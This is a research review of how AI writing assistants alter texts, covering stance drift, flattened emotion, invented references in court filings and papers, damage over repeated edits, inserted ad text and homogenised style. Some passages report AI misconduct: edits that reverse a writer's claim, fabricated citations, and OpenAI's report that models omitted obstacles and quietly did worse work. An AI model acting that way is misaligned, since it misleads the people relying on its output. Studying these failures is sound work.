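The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," was closer to what its name suggests. But the models also had the expert's feedback, which could include requests for better evidence or a clearer claim, so they had to reconcile two conflicting requests. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks only for grammar fixes gives the model no such feedback. When the researchers also left it out, the average shift in gpt-5-mini's embeddings fell from 0.042 to 0.013, and Gemini's from 0.033 to 0.012.

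A stricter prompt makes grammar edits even smaller. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, told models to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation in short messages, and the models altered 2–6% of the tokens. When asked to "polish this message before I send it", the same models altered 10–36%.

### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

Grammar edits can still reverse a writer's meaning. The student who thought that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

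The student thought the disadvantages were at least as large as the advantages, but the edited essay reverses that comparison. It still concludes that America is not ready, which no longer follows. The student doubted whether the cars were worth having. The edit adds a clause about waiting to reap their advantages, which treats the cars as worth having and leaves only the timing in question.

None of this corrects any grammar. A student checking for errors would find none and could easily miss the change, since the new sentence has the same structure and subject as the old one. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples rather than a count.

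### Which way the edits lean

Changes of position can be counted only if each text's original position is known. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) therefore used sentences and tweets on 13 contested topics that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against. They tested nine models from five families. In one task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the other, they received a tweet with a request such as "Improve the following post", much like a feature LinkedIn offered for more than two years. The researchers gave every model a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

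Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers defined bias as the stance of the edited text minus the stance of the original:

β = y − x

For example, one feminist tweeter joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". The tweet scored 0.704, and Llama-3.1-8B's version, which described the writer as "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so β was +0.261. Because the researchers sampled equal numbers of texts from each side, a model that only made every text more emphatic would push the two sides in opposite directions, and its average bias would be close to zero.

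All nine models' edits leaned toward one side on most topics, and the models largely leaned the same way. The edits favoured gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and went against atheism and the death penalty, according to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

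Some of this may happen because a model asked to make a post more engaging tends to write positively about whatever the post is about. Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved tweets in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a party preference.

The models' stated opinions explain part of the bias in their edits. The researchers asked each model for a statement about each topic, scored the statements and compared the scores with the bias. The correlation was .41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation. In a separate test, they gave gemma-3-12b-it a range of ideological viewpoints before it edited. Its bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

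Atheism is an exception. The models spoke favourably of it when asked directly, but their edits tended to move tweets against it. The paper does not establish why, but its examples suggest an explanation. Many tweets labelled as against atheism simply express faith, while some labelled as in favour mock religion, so making the posts warmer strengthens the first kind and softens the second. For example, gemma-3-12b-it rewrote a tweet saying that Jesus "wasn't real" to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us", whether or not people believe he was divine. A tendency towards polite wording could produce this edit without any view about God.

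The scoring may exaggerate how much polishing changes a text's meaning. One text, by someone who was scared of ending up as a vicar, had its score fall from 0.231 to 0.061, further against atheism, after a model added a request for prayers. Neither version takes a position on atheism. The classifiers seem to have responded partly to how religious the text sounded.

### When the edited post changes sides

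The main analysis leaves out posts that crossed from one side to the other, because people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them. The appendix reports how often this happened:

| Topic and direction of the change | gemma-3-12b-it | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, against to for | 61% | 52% | 19% |
| Feminism, for to against | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change, against to for | 57% | 47% | 15% |
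| Atheism, for to against | 19% | 17% | 2% |
| Atheism, against to for | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Death penalty, for to against | 22% | 21% | 11% |
| Death penalty, against to for | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |

(The death penalty figures come from the task of turning an argument into a post.)

The first two models are small ones that anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the audit, changed a tweet's side much less often, and its changes on atheism leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Some of the changes in the table are probably scoring errors, since the classifiers misclassify about 18% of the feminism tweets even before any editing. But random errors alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern.

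Some of the reversals came from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked the United Nations for its alarm about cracking ice and ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". A Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere post about thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag "ClimateAction". Most writers would notice that change, but they are less likely to notice an edit that keeps their position and makes them sound more or less certain than they are.

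### The same embeddings, opposite conclusions

The classifiers in this audit compare embeddings, as did Abdulhai and colleagues when they drew arrows between drafts and revisions. Researchers disagree about whether embeddings can show a change of meaning. Two papers that used the same embedding model, MiniLM, reached opposite conclusions.

The second, van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026), tested newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 300 personal stories. Its prompts included a request to improve the story while preserving its meaning. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. On average, the rewrites scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84 against their originals, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. Van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed form, not content. *The Shrinking Landscape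 of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that core content survives polishing, based on similarity scores from a different embedding model, 87% of which were above 0.95.

The papers' results are compatible because they compare the rewrites with different baselines. Random pairs are a lenient baseline, since almost any rewrite of a breakup story will resemble it more than a story about health insurance does. The students' own revisions are a stricter baseline. A rewrite can easily be much closer to its original than a random text is and still change it several times more than the author would have.

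A change in either claims or style can move an embedding, so neither comparison separates the two. The parallel arrows in the editing study might mean that the models pushed every essay toward supporting self-driving cars, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, or equally that they pushed every essay toward the same formal style. The audit's stance scores are better evidence of a change in position because the classifiers were trained on texts with known stances. However, the vicar's score shows that the classifiers can also confuse a text's subject with its opinion.

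A rewrite that is very similar to the original can also change its meaning. In one of the stories, an insurance executive advises, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Gemini changes this to "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown," which turns mild advice about particular opportunities into a firm rule about life in general. Across the whole set, retrospective phrases such as "looking back" became more common, and words that mark reasons, such as "because", became rarer. A story can therefore lose some of the narrator's explanation of why things happened, even if the rewrite keeps every event.

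The newer models seem to remove fewer pronouns. First-person pronouns fell by only about 9%, while all pronouns fell by 40–60% in the student essays. But it is hard to tell a personal story without "I", so the difference may come from the kind of text rather than improvement in the models. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the stylistic changes by 32%, but it affected pronouns less than most other features.

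### What happens to anger and other feelings

The findings on emotion also seem to conflict. In the student essays, the models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, and emotion words rose by 14% in the personal stories. But polishing made tweets less emotional in a Warwick Business School study described in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026). The researchers had a model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. Strongly positive tweets became less positive, and strongly negative ones less negative. This happened even when they told the model to preserve the sentiment or focus on grammar, and when they switched to a more advanced model.

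The starting text probably explains much of the difference. Chen and Chen found that Llama-3.1-8B made messages read as more distressed whatever their starting level, but the increase was 0.61 standard deviations for calm messages and only 0.27 for the most distressed, which narrowed the range. Student essays and recollections are mostly calm, so there is room to add emotional words, whereas an angry tweet already has more that a model could remove.

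Hostility and rudeness suffered most. One message in the study predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and Llama polished it into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". To measure the loss, Chen and Chen trained a classifier to predict how toxic human raters had found each original message. They then gave it the polished versions and checked how well its scores still matched those ratings:

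retention = correlation with the ratings after polishing / correlation before polishing

| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keep the meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Polish, keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
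| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

The choice of model matters as much as the request. Qwen followed the instruction about tone by changing almost nothing, while Llama rewrote as much as before. Rewording alone does not explain the loss of the toxicity signal, because translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens but retained 92% of the signal.

People who ask for help with an angry email may well want it to sound calmer, and for them this is good editing. But it changes the meaning when the strength of the feeling is part of the message. A customer furious about a third failed repair and one mildly annoyed about a first may end up sending nearly the same complaint. Even a reader who knows that people use these tools cannot fully correct for this. After retraining on polished messages, the classifier recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal,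 because messages that had differed in hostility now read almost alike.

The grammar results are harder to reconcile, because Chen and Chen found almost no loss from grammar-only requests, while the Warwick team still found some flattening. The Warwick summary does not give the size of that effect. The prompts may explain the difference, since a model that has to paraphrase a tweet has more freedom than one that may only correct it.

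### What human judges could add

None of these studies asked people whether an edited text still meant the same thing. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend adding human participants, partly to guard against classifier errors, and Chen and Chen want people to read the polished messages. Van Nuenen says it is unclear which of the measured changes readers would notice.

One way to find out would be to give each reader either the original or the edited version, without saying which, and ask them to write down the main claim, the reasons for it and how sure the writer seems. If the edit had reversed a reason, as in the self-driving essay, the readers' answers would differ even if the embedding had barely changed. Two people should read each version, because readers of the same text also disagree, and only differences larger than that disagreement would count as a change in meaning.

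The writers would have to judge the edits too. Readers can say that a text sounds more certain without "perhaps", but only the student knows whether the word expressed a real doubt or was just a habit. Röttger and colleagues asked writers which version better reflected their opinion, but the writers compared whole paragraphs, so the result does not show which edits they would have rejected.

Giving a professional copy editor the same drafts and instructions would also help. Students revising their own work may change little because they are tired or attached to their sentences, and a good editor might change much more without altering a claim. If so, comparing the models only with students would make the problem look worse than it is. If the models changed claims and hedges that the editor left alone, it would be much harder to dismiss those changes as ordinary editing.

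## How often do assistants add or remove content the writer did not ask for?

Invented references are the best-documented kind of false content that assistants add, because anyone can check whether a cited book exists, while a change of tone is hard to score. In most audited research archives, invented references make up less than 1% of all references, though that share has risen steeply since 2023. There is much less evidence on how often assistants insert advertising or leave things out.

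### Invented cases in court filings

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for legal research. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

That case is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. (A hallucination is plausible but false output from a model.) The database covers cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus some allegations that Charlotin judges worth including. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor.

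This total can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI help. It also excludes fabrications that nobody caught or that no judge wrote about.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. It gained about three cases a day until mid-December, and the pace has stayed near five a day since. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts rarely recheck the citations in closed cases, so better detection would mostly add new ones.

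Tests with a fixed set of questions can be used to calculate a hallucination rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. These figures describe the tools' answers, and lawyers may catch many of the errors before filing.

### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the government's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The A$440,000 report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

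In letters it released, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says Deloitte used AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Although these requests were modest, Deloitte accepted that using AI this way had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without mentioning AI.

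Several of the errors in Deloitte's report distorted real material. The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had not written, although she had published blog posts with similar titles. It also quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Three days before Deloitte delivered the report, an official sent the firm a list of broken links and missing page numbers in the footnotes, but the list didn't mention the invented works.

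Once the errors became public, staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked each reference. They could not find some of the works. Other entries had a wrong date, and one had swapped the first names of two real authors. People make mistakes like these without any software, so the number of flagged references doesn't show how many AI invented. GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, counted 19 invented references out of 141, or 13%, but that figure comes from a single report that people examined because they already suspected it.

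Deloitte corrected the references, said its findings were unaffected and refunded part of the fee.

### Conference papers

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They published a list of 100 invented references, each checked by a person, from 51 papers. One paper contained at least 13 of them, and another had two references that listed the author as "Firstname Lastname".

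The NeurIPS board responded that even if 1.1% of papers contain such references, the papers' content is not necessarily invalid, as Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board suggested that some authors had given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This seems to have happened in at least one case. A team that wrote about automated scientific discovery said it had meant to cite a real paper called "Mine your own view". The published reference kept the real paper's first author but had a different title and different co-authors.

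The 1.1% is probably too low, because GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but listed only 100. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are likely hallucinated. They counted works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. Because they call these references only "likely" hallucinated, some may be false alarms.

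In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report invented references in 50 of the 300 submissions they scanned from ICLR 2026, another AI conference. That rate is probably too high for the conference as a whole. It would mean more than 3,000 of the nearly 20,000 submissions had invented references, yet GPTZero itself predicted only hundreds. ICLR (2026) says it rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and it rejected only 779 submissions, or 4%, for rule violations of all kinds. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may also have contained invented references.

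In 2026, ACL, a conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in over 100 papers it had already accepted. It first rejected them, then decided they must go through the normal resubmission process. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

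### How reliable the rates are

Software that checks references also makes errors, and these can far outnumber the invented references it finds. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracted that figure in November. The software had read the citations from PDF files and often captured stray text along with the identifiers, so lookups for real works failed. A new check of the papers' source files found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven of them were in two papers. Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of the real work they misdescribed, so a checker that only followed the link would have passed them.

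Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid judging references individually. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles matched no known work even before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or obscure sources, so the researchers treat only the increase since then as invention:

invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

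By August 2025, invented references made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The share was 0.39% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The share of affected papers is much higher because papers in the study cite about 44 works on average. About 85% of the unmatched references that the team traced from bioRxiv preprints were still in the versions that journals published.

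The method assumes that the rate of ordinary errors has not changed. If anything else made titles harder to match after 2022, the method counts those unmatched titles as invented. It also misses real titles with invented authors, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

A study in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* count omits any fabricated references that the screening missed, which could explain part of the gap. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both studies show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

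Counts of this kind do not include real references that do not support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think these are more common than invented references, and finding them requires reading the cited work.

### Damage over repeated edits

Writers often send the same document back to an assistant many times, and each pass could damage a part they wanted to keep. Suppose each edit independently alters a given passage with probability 2%. The chance that the passage has changed after n edits is

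P(altered) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 33% after 20 edits.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage in real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. The researchers paired each editing task with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model had to split a non-profit's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so they could measure damage without writing an answer key.

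They ran ten of these round trips in a row, 20 edits in total, and compared the result with the original using software written for each field. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredient list doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 does.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure |
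|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

On average, the three best models lost about 25%, and the full set of 19 lost 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models did almost no damage.

About 80% of the total loss came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, which are round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points. A document can therefore come back intact several times and then lose a great deal at once, so a writer who checks only the first few edits could easily miss the damage. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot because nothing is missing.

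The failures were also less evenly spread than the 2% example assumes. Claude 4.6 Opus had a critical failure in 13.7% of first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of its runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 50% did. Some documents and tasks are probably much riskier than others. If the same is true of passages, fewer than 33% would change after 20 edits, but the risky passages would be very likely to change.

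A loss of 25% is too pessimistic for ordinary polishing, because many of the tasks reorganised whole documents, the models also received irrelevant files, and nobody checked the work between edits. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart, and companies have released stronger models since. But scores were lower for longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 60 with documents of 10,000. The scores depend largely on items that software can pick out, such as ingredients, so they are weak evidence of how often a model drops a qualification like "perhaps".

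### Advertising in pull requests

A pull request is a developer's proposal to change shared code, with a written description for reviewers. In March 2026, a colleague of the Australian developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's Copilot assistant to fix a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed it and also added a line to the description promoting Raycast, another company's app, as Windows Central reported. Manson had not known that Copilot could edit other people's descriptions, according to TechSpot (2026).

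A search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* quotes a figure of 1.5 million from the news site Neowin, but that figure covers all such "tips", including ones for Slack and Teams. GitHub began withdrawing the feature within hours of the complaints spreading.

According to the news summary site Particle News, GitHub said it had intended the tips for pull requests that Copilot created, but a programming error had added them to pull requests written by people. Raycast said it had no advertising deal. If GitHub's account is right, both totals probably include many pull requests in which Copilot wrote the whole description, so neither total measures how often Copilot altered a person's text.

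The inserted text sat next to a hidden label marking it as a Copilot tip, which suggests that ordinary software added a fixed message after the model had finished. This made the text easy to find and remove. If a company instead instructed its model to praise a product while rewriting, the wording would vary and there would be no set phrase to search for.

### Problems the assistant does not mention

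An assistant can also leave out something the writer needs to know. If someone asks it to update last year's figures from a spreadsheet that is missing, a finished-looking document with no warning is worse than an error message. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that its new models left out such obstacles more often than their predecessor in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI also reported that month that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. Neither report shows how often this happens when people ask for help with a letter or an essay.

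Long sessions can also cause omissions. When a session becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software has usually replaced the earlier part with a summary. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says each summary can leave out details, and describes a new feature that lets the model keep notes instead. The company's examples come from programming, but a writer's early request to keep a caveat could get lost in the same way.

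## Do writing assistants make people's writing more alike?

In most experiments, people who use the same assistant write more alike, usually by a small or moderate amount, though some ways of using a model seem to avoid this. Evidence from everyday writing mostly agrees with the experiments, but it rarely shows that AI caused the change. Writers can't detect the similarity by checking their own work, because it shows up only when someone compares many texts.

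### Four kinds of sameness

Imagine that thirty residents write to the paper about Mill Street, all with the same assistant. Their letters could share wording, if half of them call the street "vibrant", or structure, if each concedes a drawback and then proposes a pilot. They could share ideas, if nearly everyone argues from safety and nobody mentions takings. They could also lose cultural references, if a grocer who would have written about trade before Eid writes about Christmas shopping instead. Each kind of sameness needs its own measure:

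| What becomes alike | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Wording | How many five-word phrases in a set of essays repeat an earlier one |
| Structure | How much texts vary in the average distance between grammatically linked words |
| Ideas | How many distinct points remain after merging those that match |
| Cultural reference | How many writers name a public figure from their own country |

Many studies use the similarity of embeddings instead. That is convenient, but it mixes all four kinds together.

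### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, some could ask for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they seemed, than stories by those who worked alone.

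Stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. The researchers measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. Unaided stories averaged about 90, and those in the one-idea and five-idea groups scored 0.87 and 0.72 points higher. These increases are about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, whose scores spanned only 8.1 points.

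Each story can improve while the collection loses variety, because raters judge one story at a time. A writer who takes a good idea from GPT-4 ends up with a better story even if a hundred other people received something similar. She can't see their stories and has no reason to turn the idea down. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

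The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a short creativity test. When these writers had five AI ideas available, raters found their stories up to 26.6% better written, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. So the stories became more alike partly because the gap in quality between weaker and stronger writers disappeared, which many people would not mind.

These writers took only a premise from the model and wrote the stories themselves, so people's writing can become more alike even when they don't copy a model's sentences.

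### An early sign that training matters

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations.

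Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than essays written without help. About 2.3% of their five-word phrases repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.9% for the unaided essays. To compare ideas, the researchers had another model list each essay's key points, then merged points with similar wording. At one similarity threshold, 12.3% of the points were repeats in essays written with InstructGPT, compared with 5.9% in the unaided essays. The gap changed with the threshold, but essays written with InstructGPT always had the fewest distinct points.

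"Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?" compared essays people wrote with GPT-3, with InstructGPT, and without a model. Essays written with InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences, were significantly less diverse than those written without a model. GPT-3 produced no significant loss of diversity, even though writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both models and each model supplied roughly a third of the text. This suggests that preference training narrows the range of text an assistant offers.

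The similarity came mainly from sentences the model wrote, since the parts people typed themselves were no more alike than usual. In *Reactive Writers*, by contrast, suggestions seemed to influence the topics of people's own sentences, but that assistant's suggestions argued for one side of an issue.

### How strongly polishing pulls styles together

Sourati and colleagues tested what happens when a model rewrites a complete draft, rather than offering inline suggestions or story ideas before the text is finished. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. The test was part of a study of seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

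Each text received a complexity score, the average of four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. The researchers report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21–50%. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a lower figure means the texts differ less in complexity.

A simple model helps to interpret those percentages. Suppose polishing moves every text a fraction *a* of the way toward a common center:

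new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × center

Every distance from the center shrinks by the factor 1 − a, and variance squares distances, so

new variance = (1 − a)² × old variance

A 21% fall leaves 0.79 of the variance, the square root of which is about 0.89, so *a* is about 11%. For a 50% fall, *a* is about 29%. Two writers whose scores were 10 points apart would end up 8.9 points apart in the first case and 7.1 in the second. Halving the variance therefore leaves most of the difference between any two writers, at least after one round of polishing.

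Real models don't pull every text equally, and they add some variation of their own. Sourati and colleagues report twelve combinations of model, request and source in detail. Variance fell in eleven of them, although one of those falls was not statistically significant. In the twelfth, Llama 3 rewrote abstracts for grammar and the variance rose by 23%, a rise that was significant on one of the paper's two tests but not the other. Variance generally falls, but it can rise with a particular model and request.

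Variance can also miss a change that all the writers share. If an assistant made every text more complex by the same amount, the variance would stay the same.

Based mainly on the embedding scores discussed earlier, the paper concludes that rewriting largely preserved content. In a useful but small check, four of its authors also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated nearly all of the pairs very similar in content.

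Rewriting weakened clues to the author's identity. The team trained classifiers on the original texts to guess traits such as party, age group and personality. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of accuracy, the score for party fell from 0.66 to 0.59 after rewriting, where random guessing would give 0.49. The errors leaned toward mistaking Republicans for Democrats. Some of the drop may be because the classifiers had not been trained on polished prose. Losing these clues can also help writers who would rather not reveal their age or politics.

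### When everyone's favourite food is pizza

Pulling everyone's writing toward a common style is a bigger problem for people whose own style is further from it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in their respective countries. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks off. The researchers randomly chose who received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They did not instruct the model to favour American culture.

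The first food the writing assistant suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but by less. To find out which country's writing had moved more toward the other's, the researchers compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing about twice as much as they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing.

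These averages compare thousands of pairs of essays, but the pairs come from only 118 people, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the result is. A separate test supports the result. A classifier could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which suggests a change in style as well as subject.

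One participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote about it with suggestions from GPT-4o, mentioned lamps, sweets, new clothes and gifts, in a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second essay is accurate, but much of it would fit a festival almost anywhere. Different people wrote the essays, so we can't say that GPT-4o is the reason the second one doesn't mention Laxmi.

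The evidence that people changed what they chose to write about is weaker. Among Indian writers, 13 of 24 without AI picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three Indian writers with AI chose sushi, and none without it did.

Indian participants also benefited. They finished about 35% faster, and the range of vocabulary in each essay rose to the American level, even as the two groups' essays became harder to tell apart. Many people writing in a second language would gladly accept that trade, especially in an email to a boss. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries. An assistant could therefore help with fluency without also suggesting cultural content such as Christmas.

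### Would using different assistants help?

If assistants had different habits, using a mix of them would preserve some variety in people's writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ by giving more than 70 of them the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Average embedding similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though the same developer makes both.

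For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. That is a lenient baseline, like the random pairs of stories in van Nuenen's study, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that it is not a matched comparison.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the original paper's threshold for strong similarity. The original responses passed that threshold two to three times as often. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it does.

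Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't find two clusters in a new sample from 15 models, but 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The rest included pickpockets, sculptors and glaciers. Anyone asking for a metaphor about time would therefore still probably get a river, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics in the new sample.

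Neither team compared the models with people, who might also think of rivers first. Thennal and Hatzel (2026) made that comparison for fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using prompts and human stories from a Reddit writing forum. Both people and software rated how similar the plots were. Stories by ten models were consistently more alike than stories by people. Switching models may help a little, but these results suggest it would not restore the variety of human writers.

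All of this applies to text that models wrote from a short request. Someone who pastes in a draft about their own shop supplies facts that no other user has, so the finished texts should differ more.

### AI habits on the web and in speech

Researchers can't randomly assign who uses AI on the web, but they can track whether AI's writing patterns spread there. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on about 490,000 English webpages. In July 2026, 10% of pages, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The same detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which roughly indicates its false positive rate.

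Pew also counted habits associated with AI in pages published after the release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| AI-associated words, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

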